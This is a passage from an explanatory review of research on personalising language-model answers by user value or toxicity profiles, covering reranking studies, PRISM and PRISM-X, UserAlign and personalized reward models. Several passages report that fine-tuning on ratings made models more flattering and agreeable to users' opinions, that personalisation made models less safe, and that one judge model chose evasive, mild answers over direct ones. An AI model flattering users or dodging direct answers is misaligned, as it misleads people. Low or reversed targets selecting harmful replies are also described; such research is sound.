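*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same company, found a similar but less consistent pattern in medical triage, where a medic must decide whom to treat first. It tested models on 62 scenarios covering attributes such as fairness and risk aversion. When given no target, Falcon 7B matched the high targets 61% of the time and the low ones 39%, but Llama 2 13B matched both almost equally often.

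Their remedy was to prompt the model five times for the desired target and five times for its opposite, then subtract the second set of votes from the first. If a model picks the same option regardless of the prompt, the votes cancel. The method raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 76% to 86% on low targets and from 80% to 83% on high targets. Falcon got worse on high targets, however, so the method depends on the model already following the prompts.

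Prompting did far better on triage than on the moral corpus. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods on the triage scenarios. Prompted models scored 66% to 75%, and two versions of Kaleido scored 81% and 83%. Prompting's better results on triage probably come from the material. Cognitive scientists wrote the triage choices so that people could easily see which attribute each one expressed, while the corpus's replies came from chatbots and weren't meant to express any particular value.

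### Candidates and users outside the test

The system chose among replies that other chatbots had written years earlier, so the test shows whether the method can choose between two answers, but not whether a model would generate answers worth choosing between. Candidates sampled from one current model would probably differ less on moral values than replies from three old chatbots, and rating errors can more easily hide small differences.

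The choice of questions also favours the method. The team sampled questions to include enough examples of rare labels and excluded cases in which every answer was equally far from the target. Both decisions make sense for measuring accuracy, but real users would often ask questions where their profile makes no difference.

The targets don't describe real people either. Each is one of 117,649 combinations of the seven levels, many of which may fit nobody. Adams and colleagues could have used the annotators' own questionnaire scores instead, and checked whether each profile leads to the reply that the annotator's rules support. They leave user studies to future work.

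### What a low target means in use

The prompts define a low score on each value as a violation of it: harm for care, cheating for fairness, oppression for liberty, betrayal for loyalty, subversion for authority and degradation for sanctity. A user who wants blunt advice might set care to 0 without realizing that this selects the most harmful candidate. If that user asked the question from the ComVas example, about a partner threatening suicide, the system would return the answer that showed the least concern for her.

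A low fairness target could also mean favouritism, since Hu and colleagues describe a lack of fairness in triage as favouring friends, members of one's own group or people of high status. A poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, applies the scoring method to a related attribute, ingroup bias. In one example, an army medic must choose between a wounded soldier from their own unit and a wounded enemy, under rules that require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. The ordinary model cites the rules and chooses to treat the enemy. With a target of 90 out of 100 for ingroup bias, the system chooses the soldier from the medic's unit.

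The method sets no limit on targets. In their ethical statement, Adams and colleagues warn that people could use similar techniques to align models with malicious aims, call for research on preventing this, and restrict the test data to research use. The only practical limit is that the system can't select a harmful answer unless a model has written it. A developer could remove dangerous candidates before scoring, or refuse care targets below the neutral 0.5. Either safeguard would lower the system's score on this test, where "burn all bridges" is the correct answer for a low-care user.

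## Re-ranking eight answers by each user's tolerance of toxic language

The targets in Adams and colleagues' test were combinations of numbers that nobody had checked against real people. Slanina's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (2026), used real people's ratings instead. Slanina re-ranked the same candidate answers under the user's own profile and, as controls that the experiments described so far lack, under the average profile and other people's profiles. The study is small, with one model and one dataset, and it measures how much toxic language people tolerate, not what they think is right. A dislike of insults overlaps with a concern for care, but it doesn't show whether someone puts loyalty before fairness.

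All four of Slanina's selectors chose answers closer to the user's preferred answer than the model's single answer was. Slanina also tested two of the selectors with other people's profiles, which on average worked just as well as the user's own.

### How PRISM records what people like

Slanina's users come from PRISM, a dataset that links people's ratings of chatbot answers to details about the raters. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants first described their background, experience with chatbots and how they wanted chatbots to behave. They then talked to chatbots, often about their values or topics people disagree about.

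*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same people, describes the rating procedure. Each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two more answers at each later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings from people in 75 countries, though the sample leans towards White, Western and English-speaking participants.

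The ratings don't record why someone liked or disliked an answer. A participant might have marked one down because it insulted somebody, was wrong or was dull, so Slanina had to infer each person's tolerance of toxic language from these overall ratings.

### A profile built from dislikes

Slanina scored every rated answer with Perspective, an automated detector of toxic language. It gives a text six scores between 0 and 1, for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. If user $u$ gave answer $p$ the rating $R_{u,p}$, and $T_c(p)$ is the answer's score on dimension $c$, the user's profile value is

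$$w_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_p d_{u,p}\,T_c(p)}{\sum_p d_{u,p}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad d_{u,p} = 1 - \frac{R_{u,p}}{100}$$

The value is an average of the toxicity a user saw, in which the answers they disliked count most. Here is an invented example with two users who rated the same three answers:

| Insult score of the answer | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 50 |
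| 0.40 | 20 | 90 |

Ana's value for insults is $(0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.40)/1.4 = 0.27$, and Ben's is 0.09, so the formula correctly rates Ana as more sensitive.

Profile values can be misleading when users have seen different answers. Suppose Carla saw three answers, each with an insult score of 0.40, and rated them all 90. Her value is 0.40, so she counts as more sensitive than Ana although she liked every insulting answer she saw. Slanina acknowledges that the profile mostly reflects how much toxic content a user saw and, to a modest extent, how they reacted to it. There is some evidence for this modest effect, since PRISM participants with higher profile values tended to choose less toxic answers when given several (correlations of −0.13 to −0.31, depending on the dimension).

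Subtracting the plain average of the scores each user saw would remove most of the problem. Ana would get +0.08, Ben −0.09 and Carla 0. A questionnaire avoids the problem altogether, because its result doesn't depend on which answers a chatbot gave. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses a standard psychological questionnaire on values.

Slanina kept the 1,326 users with enough ratings and converted each profile value to a percentile. A user at the 90th percentile for insults has a higher value than 90% of the others.

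### Four ways to choose among eight answers

The test used 200 PRISM prompts in four equal groups, which ranged from questions about violence to everyday requests. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, wrote eight answers at a temperature of 0.8. The selector then chose one for the person who had written the prompt. Slanina ran this four times with different random seeds, for a total of 800 cases per selector.

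Two of the selectors are language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each reads the user's profile and the eight answers in random order, then returns a ranking. The other two are distance rules that use only scores from Detoxify, a free detector similar to Perspective, and pick the answer whose score is closest to a target.

If a user is at percentile $q_c$ on dimension $c$, the target is $100 - q_c$, so a more sensitive user gets a less toxic target. The first rule, *weighted distance*, picks the answer with the lowest value of

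$$\sum_c q_c\,\bigl|x_c - (100 - q_c)\bigr|$$

where $x_c$ is the answer's toxicity, also as a percentile. Take a user at the 90th percentile for insults and the 20th for profanity, and ignore the other four dimensions. The targets are 10 for insults and 80 for profanity. An answer at 15 for insults and 20 for profanity scores $90 \times 5 + 20 \times 60 = 1{,}650$. An answer at 40 and 80 matches the profanity target exactly but scores $90 \times 30 = 2{,}700$, so the first answer wins. The weights keep the rule from pushing swearing on someone who merely tolerates it.

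This protection fails for someone who is tolerant on every dimension. If a user is at the 20th percentile on all six, the weights are equal and cancel out, so the rule favors answers at the 80th percentile of toxicity. A user who merely tolerated rude answers would then get them.

The second rule uses *Mahalanobis distance*, which adjusts for scores that tend to rise together. An insulting answer usually also scores high on toxicity and profanity, so the weighted rule counts the same rudeness three times. Mahalanobis distance counts the shared part only once.

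The selector chooses from the same eight candidates for every profile, so for the two distance rules any difference between profiles comes from the choice alone. Personalising at an earlier stage makes this comparison harder, because a new profile then produces new text. In another thesis from the same project, *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, Florea (2026) personalised the prompt. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, Coroi (2026) steered the model while it wrote.

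### Closer than a single answer

Slanina measured fit against the PRISM answer that the user had preferred. Perspective scored both that answer and the selected one, and the error is the average gap between their scores over the six dimensions. The error shows only whether the two answers are about equally toxic, so an answer that took the opposite moral view could have an error of 0.

The model's single answer had an average error of 0.0198, and a random candidate from the pool had 0.0189. The four selectors scored between 0.0142 and 0.0152, which is 23–28% below the single answer. Oracle selection, which uses the preferred answer, reached 0.0055. The gain over the single answer remained after Slanina accounted for the same 200 prompts appearing four times.

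The absolute gain is small, about half a point on a 100-point scale. Most of it came from prompts about violence, self-harm and threats, where the eight answers differed most. The two judges and the weighted rule performed too similarly to rank. The rules run in under a second for free, while each call to a judge took about 30 seconds and cost two or three cents, so there is little reason to pay for a judge if the aim is to match toxicity.

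An answer can have a lower error and still be worse. For the prompt "how many would you kill?", the single answer said that killing even one human being is always wrong, and Perspective gave it a toxicity of 0.33. The weighted rule replaced it with "I love everything about humanity", which scored 0.04, close to the preferred answer's 0.02. This lowered the error but removed a plain moral statement because the detector had scored it as toxic.

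### Whose profile made the difference?

The table compares the error for each user's own profile with the error for the population-mean profile and for profiles taken at random from other users. Slanina tested the random profiles only with the two distance rules.

| Selector | Own profile | Population-mean profile | Own minus mean | Other users' profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0142 | 0.0144 | −0.0002 | not tested |
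| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0145 | 0.0151 | −0.0005 | not tested |
| Weighted distance | 0.0143 | 0.0135 | +0.0008 | 0.0144 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0152 | 0.0175 | −0.0023 | 0.0152 |

For the weighted rule, the average profile did better than the user's own. For Mahalanobis distance, the user's own profile beat the average one by 0.0023, but other people's profiles did exactly as well as the user's own (last column). The average profile must therefore suit this rule badly for some reason unrelated to the individual user.

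Slanina repeated the random swap many times. Other people's profiles gave an error at least as low as users' own profiles in 42% of the shuffles for the weighted rule and 59% for Mahalanobis distance. These shares are p-values, and they would be near zero if users' own profiles had a real effect. On this measure, a user's own profile added almost nothing to the gain over a single answer.

The judges did slightly better with the user's own profile, but without the random swap we can't tell whether someone else's profile would have worked as well. Slanina also found that 41% of the judges' picks changed under the average profile. Both judges run at a temperature of 1, so some picks would change between two runs with the same profile, and the thesis doesn't report how many.

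### The case for a personal effect

Slanina nevertheless concludes that the selection is personal and that average error is too coarse a measure to show it, and offers three tests as support.

In one test, Slanina compared how much the selector had lowered each kind of toxicity for a user with how sensitive the user was to it according to the profile. The median correlation was between 0.43 and 0.51 for the four selectors, and fell to about 0.2 with other people's profiles. This is convincing evidence that the selectors follow the profile, but not that the profile describes the user. The selector uses the profile to choose which kinds of toxicity to reduce, so Carla's answers would become less insulting whether or not her profile described her accurately.

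Slanina also measured the *boundary-violation rate*, which is how often the chosen answer was more toxic than the user's preferred one on the dimensions where that user was above the 50th percentile. For the weighted rule, the rate was 41.2% with the user's own profile, 42.8% with the average profile and 44.5% with a random user's. The difference between the user's own profile and a random one is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). The result for Mahalanobis distance was weaker (p = 0.07), and there was no effect for the judges.

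The same profile guides the choice of answer and determines where violations are counted. A user's own profile would therefore produce a lower violation rate than a random one even if the profiles had been assigned by lottery and meant nothing. A user assigned a profile that included sensitivity to insults would get less insulting answers, and the test would count violations only for insults and the other dimensions in that profile. The measure also counts only answers that are too toxic, so a selector that always took the mildest candidate would do very well on it. Slanina chose average error as the main measure to avoid rewarding that strategy.

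A fair test would split each user's ratings in half, build the steering profile from one half and use the other half to decide which dimensions count, so that profiles drawn at random would fail.

The remaining test replaced the weights $q_c$ with equal ones. The error rose from 0.0143 to 0.0158 for the weighted rule and from 0.0152 to 0.0190 for Mahalanobis distance, both statistically significant increases. Using other people's profiles gave errors of 0.0144 and 0.0152, so uneven weights help even when they come from another user's profile.

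The earlier example suggests why. With equal weights, the answer at 15 for insults and 20 for profanity is $5 + 60 = 65$ away from the targets, and the answer at 40 and 80 is 30 away, so the ruder answer is chosen. Equal weights fully count the high targets for language a user tolerates. This pulls the choice away from mild answers, which made up most of the preferred answers in PRISM. It is less clear what changed for Mahalanobis distance, since the formula in the thesis has no sensitivity weights to replace.

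The profiles therefore change which answer people get. But the thesis doesn't show that a user's own profile brings the answer closer to what that user prefers, and the direct test of this found no difference. A stronger personal effect could still exist, because these profiles mostly measured exposure, and a selector has little to personalise when everyone prefers fairly mild answers.

### A test with returning participants

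*PRISM-X* gives better evidence on the same question because people judged the results themselves. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The four were the ordinary model, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings, and one fine-tuned with a separate learned representation for each user. All were built on the same small Llama model that Slanina used, except for some of the prompted versions.

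Participants rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary model on a 100-point scale, and the model tuned on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the gain came from learning what people in general like. The remaining 1.5 points, which came from tuning to the individual, were a small but statistically significant effect. The model with a description of the user in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the ordinary model, largely because its answers were shorter.

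The study is also relevant to AI judges that choose on a user's behalf. The researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's background, stated values and four conversations, and asked it to rank the conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A newer model than GPT-4o may do better, but the profile in the prompt left out much of what made people prefer one conversation to another.

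### Milder answers than people wanted

All four selectors tended to choose answers that were less toxic than the one the user preferred. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour. The preferred answer said that such arguments often rest on "religious or moral beliefs, rather than on evidence or scientific facts". Perspective scored it 0.24 for toxicity and 0.28 for identity attack. The weighted rule chose an answer that scored 0.02 and 0.004. That answer said supporters don't mean to hurt anyone because "they don't intend to prevent abortions from happening".

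That makes no sense, since a ban is meant to prevent abortions. The selector chose a confused answer over a pointed one because the detector scored the confused one as milder. On moral questions, criticism of a group's reasons can easily look like an attack on the group.

GPT-5.4 went furthest in this direction. When the question was whether Joe Biden is more racist than Donald Trump, the participant preferred an answer with a toxicity of 0.34 that compared the two directly. Claude chose one at 0.32 that called some of Trump's statements bigoted. GPT-5.4 chose one at 0.10 that said it depends how one measures racism, then moved on to policy achievements. GPT-5.4 still had the lowest average error, because most preferred answers are mild and a cautious choice is usually close to them. Caution works badly in the minority of cases in which the user wanted a direct answer.

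### Facts lost to sampling

Slanina also ran the selectors on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The model got 65.3% right when it always took the most likely token. When it sampled eight answers at a temperature of 0.8, one picked at random was right 58.4% of the time. The distance rules scored 56.8% and 56.2%, so most of their drop in accuracy came from sampling rather than from how they chose among the answers.

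One question was how many stars are on the American flag, and the eight candidate answers included 50, 51 and 13. None of these is toxic, so the distance rules could not use toxicity to tell them apart, and they chose 51 and 13. Both judges chose 50. Although their instructions mentioned only toxicity, the judges also favoured correct answers. With randomly assigned user profiles, GPT-5.4 scored 62.2% and Claude scored 67.9%. Both did better than a random pick, but only Claude did better than the model's unsampled answers, and only slightly.

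Slanina suggests a lower temperature for factual questions. A designer could also check the candidates for factual errors before applying the user's profile. This check would also matter for moral advice, because a mild answer about a faulty heater is of little use if it gets the danger wrong.

### Objections to a separate standard for each user

Personal profiles would raise concerns even if they worked well. Slanina takes several of these from *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), which describes what could go wrong when a model adapts to one person.

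If a system shows people what they already like and then learns from their ratings, it may gradually hide everything else. A single standard for all users can do this to everyone at once, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalising only replaces one collective echo chamber with a small one for each user.

Recent experiments give this worry some support. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without information about the user. When given this information, the models offered a narrower range of options and agreed more readily with the user's opinions. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's ratings made the models more flattering. Participants also rated flattering answers higher, even after the researchers allowed for length, so a system that learns from ratings will tend to learn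 to agree with its users.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found across nine models that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence from the user's beliefs depended on the role the model was playing. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Five days is too short to show whether someone's moral views narrow over time.

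Slanina replies that re-ranking is reversible, that the system can log every choice, and that the target is the user's own level rather than the lowest possible toxicity. The log would help an auditor more than a user, who never sees the other seven answers. Aiming for the user's own level helps less than it should, because all four selectors still ended up on the mild side. A simple remedy would be a button that shows the candidate furthest from the user's profile, which the system has already written.

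Toxicity detectors are known to misjudge minority dialects and text that mentions identity groups. In this experiment, Perspective scored both the answers behind each profile and the final results, so a bias in Perspective could distort a profile without the resulting error showing up in the final scores. Slanina reports that the average error, as measured by Perspective, fell for every ethnic group, but the 50 cases from Black participants come from only about a dozen prompts, each repeated four times.

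Language-model judges avoid the fixed scores but may have their own biases. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports that researchers gave six models different political personas and asked them to judge thousands of hateful texts and memes. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but they shifted the judgements in consistent ideological directions. A judge that is given a user's profile could shift in a similar way.

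Reversing the targets would make the same system show sensitive users the most hurtful answers. Slanina admits that logging and reversibility don't prevent this if the operator has bad intentions.

Slanina notes that a profile could help identify someone or reveal sensitive facts, and argues that a real service would have to treat it as specially protected data under European law and let users inspect and delete it. A profile of six numbers reveals less than a full chat history, but the service needs the rated conversations to compute it. If the service then deleted those conversations, it could not correct the profile later.

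### Where the limits should lie

These objections are arguments for limits more than for a single standard. The main proposal for such limits comes from Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*. It has three tiers, and no tier can override the one above it:

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The model's developer, following the law | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
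| Optional rules | The developer or the company that runs the application | Present several viewpoints on contested topics |
| Personal preferences | The user | Tone, length, political or moral outlook within the rules above |

Re-ranking fits this scheme well because the system can remove candidates that break the first tier, apply the company's rules, and then use the user's profile to choose among the rest. If all eight candidates fail, it has to write more or refuse. Such limits seem necessary in practice. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of adapting models to individuals and found that personalisation could make a model's behaviour up to 20% less safe.

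The middle tier is the contested one. In the 2024 version, Kirk and colleagues accept that one company might allow far-right and far-left personas while another permits only centrist ones. Users can then choose between providers, but companies set the limits of moral personalisation as a business decision.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, tries to decide what to personalize by who bears the consequences. Style and tone mainly affect the user, so the user should control them. Factual accuracy and content that harms others should be the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, which fall in between, a system may adapt to the user only with safeguards, such as a profile the user can see and correct. Gârbacea also argues that a common standard has its own risk, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models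 led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

The distinction works for toxic language in a private chat, where the user is usually the only person who reads the insults. It works less well for moral advice, which is mostly about other people. For example, the decision whether to report a friend who cheated affects the friend and the other students, regardless of the user's profile. Under a strict interpretation, almost no moral answer could be personalised, while under a loose one, a user who cares little about others could get advice that harms other people. One workable compromise is to use the profile to choose which considerations an answer puts first, but require every answer to mention serious harm to others.

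There is more agreement on how a system should learn a person's preferences. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask people directly, or use their explicit ratings, at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. Slanina's profiles fall between the two, because participants gave the ratings deliberately but nobody told them that these would be used to estimate how much abuse they could tolerate. Slanina recommends asking users directly in future work, which would also avoid confusing a dislike of toxic answers with merely having seen many of them.

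## Choosing by personal taste and style

Slanina had to guess people's tolerance of toxic language from ratings they had given for other reasons. Two other experiments used better information about each user and tested personal selection more thoroughly than any study of morals has. In one, people chose between dinner suggestions or between pictures. The other tried to match each person's writing style and what they look for in a product.

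### Narrowing down a taste with paired comparisons

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, which learns what users want from their choices between candidate answers, so they don't have to describe their taste. The user asks a question such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?", and a model writes 20 candidates. UserAlign shows the user two at a time and asks which is better. After a few rounds, it returns the candidate that best fits the user's choices.

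To learn from a choice, the software needs a list of numbers for each candidate, its *features*. It assumes that the user has a hidden weight for each feature. The *Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, a standard description of how people choose between two options, then gives the chance that the user prefers candidate $y$ to candidate $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))}}$$

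Here $\phi(y)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ is the list of weights. $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$ is a weighted sum like the one Dognin and colleagues use for moral profiles, except that the software has to work out the weights and a weight can be negative. If two candidates have the same sum, each wins half the time. A candidate whose sum is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose sum is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

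One of the team's tests uses only two features, how spicy a dish is and how plant-based it is. Here is an invented example of that kind:

| Dish | Spice | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Chicken fajitas | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Mushroom risotto | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Vegetable green curry | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Dana prefers mild, plant-based food, with weights of −1.2 for spice and 2.75 for plants. The risotto has the highest sum (1.31) and the curry comes next (0.35).

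The software doesn't know Dana's weights. It keeps a *confidence set*, which contains all the weights that are still compatible with her choices. At the start it assumes only that the list of weights has a length of at most 3, so with two features the possible weights fill a disc of radius 3. If Dana then prefers $y$ to $y'$, the software takes her at her word and keeps only the weights that satisfy

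$$\theta\cdot(\phi(y)-\phi(y')) \geq 0$$

This draws a straight line through the centre of the disc and discards everything on one side of it.

Each question pits the current favourite against a challenger. The favourite is the candidate with the highest sum under the weights that best explain the choices so far. The challenger is the candidate that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights still in the set $\Theta$. That margin is

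$$B = \max_{y',\;\theta\in\Theta}\; \theta\cdot(\phi(y')-\phi(y_{\text{favourite}}))$$

and the software stops asking when $B$ falls to a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the designer sets. Suppose the roast chicken happens to be the first favourite. The curry could beat it by 3, more than any other dish could, so the software asks about those two.

| Question | Dana's choice | Weights left in the set | Largest possible lead over the new favourite |
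|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken or curry? | Curry | Half of the disc | 1.44 (risotto over curry) |
| Curry or risotto? | Risotto | About a tenth of the disc | 0 |

After two questions, no other dish scores higher than the risotto under any weights left in the set, so the software stops asking and recommends it. Its estimate of Dana's weights is still rough, but it is precise enough to choose among these four dishes.

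### The price of taking every choice at face value

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, people sometimes pick the option they like less. Dana would choose the curry over the risotto 28% of the time. If she did so in the second round, the software would discard her true weights. It would then ask her to choose between the curry and fajitas, and if she chose the curry, it would stop without offering the risotto again.

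Pădurean and colleagues also built a cautious version that allows for such slips. For each list of weights $\theta$, it computes a loss $\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)$, the sum of $-\log P$ over the user's $t$ choices so far, which measures how badly those weights explain the choices. It keeps every $\theta$ whose loss is within an allowance $\beta_t$ of the lowest. They prove that with 95% probability this set always contains the true weights, and that the chosen candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

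The guarantee requires many comparisons. With two features, the published formula sets the allowance at about 71 after 24 comparisons, and each choice can add at most 3 to the difference between two losses. So the cautious version can't rule out any weights before the 24th comparison.

Pădurean and colleagues confirmed how slow this is in simulations where GPT-4o-mini played users with short written personas and chose between dinner suggestions. Each suggestion was described by 64 features from a small language model. The researchers measured the *win rate*, how often the simulated user preferred the selected candidate to the model's default answer at temperature 0. With $\varepsilon$ at 0, UserAlign had a win rate of 99% after an average of 19 questions. The cautious version reached the limit of 199 questions and had a win rate of 85%.

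Asking 19 questions to choose among 20 candidates saves little. If someone's choices are consistent, testing the winner of each comparison against the next candidate also finds the favourite in 19 steps, with no mathematics. UserAlign is worth the added complexity when it stops early or the pool is large. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it won every time after an average of 11 questions. With a pool of 1,000 dinner suggestions, it won 87% of the time after five questions and 97% after twenty.

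### The study of 960 people

GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 is an unusually consistent simulated user, so the team also recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw one question, about food or about an image such as concept art for a videogame hero. Half played a persona and half chose by their own preferences. Each made ten comparisons for food or twenty for images, then compared the selected candidate with the model's default answer without knowing which was which. A session took about seven and a half minutes and paid $1.80.

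The study compared UserAlign with a simpler method that asks about random pairs and then estimates the weights in the same way. These are the win rates for people who chose by their own preferences:

| How the system chose the candidate | Food, 5 questions | Food, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, without asking | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
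| After questions about random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

The candidate UserAlign selected clearly beat both the default answer and a random candidate. Random candidates lost to the default more often than they won, so the improvement came from the selection rather than from a pool of generally better answers.

Most of that difference came from asking any questions at all. Five questions about random pairs raised the win rate for food by almost 30 points, and UserAlign's choice of questions added 6 more. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so only the 9-point lead after ten food questions comes close to clear evidence that UserAlign's questions beat random ones. Real tastes were also harder to learn than assigned ones. After twenty questions, people who played a persona preferred UserAlign's image 90% of the time, compared with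 82% for people who followed their own taste.

Two things could have inflated the win rates. The procedure keeps the current favourite on screen and tests it against challengers, so by the end participants had often picked the same answer several times and may have preferred it to an unfamiliar default partly out of habit. The study also lacks the swap that Slanina ran, so the system may only have found answers that everyone likes. With ten questions per topic and 120 people in each setting, about a dozen people answered each question. Showing them one another's selected answers would have settled whether the gain was personal.

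The pool of answers also mattered. Half of it came from plain sampling. For the other half, the model first listed interests that different people might have and then wrote one answer for each. In one published pool for the dinner question, all ten plainly sampled suggestions contain chicken or shrimp. The simulated user in that example eats only plants, so none of those ten would have suited them, however many questions they were asked.

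### A larger pool and the same reward model

UserAlign needs the user's time for every new question. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, use what the person has already written or reviewed instead, and study how the gain from selection changes as the pool grows. Their nine datasets cover three kinds of task:

- short texts in the user's style (news headlines, titles of scientific papers, tweets)
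- long answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society
- explanations of why a product or place would suit the user, for Amazon, Yelp and Google

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote up to 64 candidates per question with part of the user's history in its prompt. The measure was word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L). For headlines, titles and tweets, the reference was the user's own text. For the long answers, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the reference to meet a human-validated list of the user's needs.

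Oracle selection, which picks the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L, kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64. The team then tried four general-purpose reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which scored the candidates using the user's history. The table shows the best reward model's improvement over a single sample with 64 candidates, as a share of the oracle's improvement. A negative figure means the chosen answer was worse than a single sample.

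| Task | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|
| Short texts | Headlines 4%, paper titles 2%, tweets 8% |
| Long answers | Arts −5%, lifestyle −5%, society 0% |
| Explanations | Amazon 23%, Yelp 6%, Google 11% |

With some reward models, choosing from a larger pool gave worse results. On paper titles, ROUGE-L fell by 0.038 with one model when the pool grew from 1 candidate to 64. These models learned to recognise answers that people in general find good. The 64 candidates are all fluent and on topic, and they differ mostly in whose style they match. A larger pool is therefore more likely to contain an answer that the reward model scores highly but the user would never have written.

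As with any oracle, part of this gap is chance. If the candidates' scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 8 would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average and the best of 64 about 2.3. Chance seems to play a large part here, because when the team also scored the pools with BLEU, another measure of shared wording, the two measures agreed on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools.

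### Reward models and individual needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested reward models on individual needs without relying on shared words. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's needs and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters scored the two similarly for accuracy and relevance, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The reward models had to pick the answer that met the user's needs.

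No reward model picked the answer the user wanted more than 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models had no information about the user, so this accuracy measures how well general good taste predicts a user's choice. It may be slightly inflated, because raters also found the unwanted answers somewhat less helpful (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 or higher for the wanted ones). When the researchers put the user's past questions in the prompt, accuracy fell. They then trained another model to turn that history into a short list of what the user would want from this particular answer. With the list in the prompt, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no user information.

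Picking the better of two answers is also easier than picking the best of many. The researchers ranked six reward models by their accuracy on pairs and again by how well they chose among 16 candidates. The rank correlation was only 0.26, so accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well a model picks from a larger set.

### A small ranker that reads hidden states

Large pools are also slow to score, because an ordinary reward model processes the question, the history and every candidate from scratch. On one graphics card, Qwen2.5-7B took 0.65 seconds to write 64 short candidates, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about 2.4 seconds to score them.

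Ma, Zhang and Zhao avoid the second reading. As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, its *hidden state*, which summarises the text up to that point. The team takes the hidden states at the last token of the question, of the user's history and of the candidate, each with 3,584 numbers. A small neural network with 2.8 million parameters turns the three lists into one score:

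$$\hat{r} = f(h_{\text{question}},\, h_{\text{history}},\, h_{\text{candidate}})$$

The same network serves every user, so a new user needs no training.

For training, the generator writes 64 candidates per question, and each candidate's label is its ROUGE-L score against the reference. The team then rescales the labels within each pool to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If three candidates score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, their labels become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This removes the difference between easy and hard questions, so the network only has to learn which candidates are better than others in the same pool. The wrong answers in training come from the same generator, so they are as fluent as those the network will score in use.

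The ranker was the best selector on all nine datasets. Unlike the reward models, it kept improving as the pool of candidates grew, although on some short texts the improvement levelled off at 16 to 32 candidates. A version with 30 million parameters closed between 12% and 66% of the gap to the oracle.

The team also fine-tuned the best general reward model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same kind of labels. It did better still, with 22% to 70%. Depending on the dataset, the ranker achieved between 45% and 94% of the larger model's gain. So the general reward models had been large enough for the task but had been trained to reward the wrong qualities.

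The small ranker scores 64 candidates in a tenth of a millisecond once the hidden states are available, but the team's software still computes those states in a separate pass, which adds 0.13 seconds. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal hidden states, so only the company itself could use the method with such a model.

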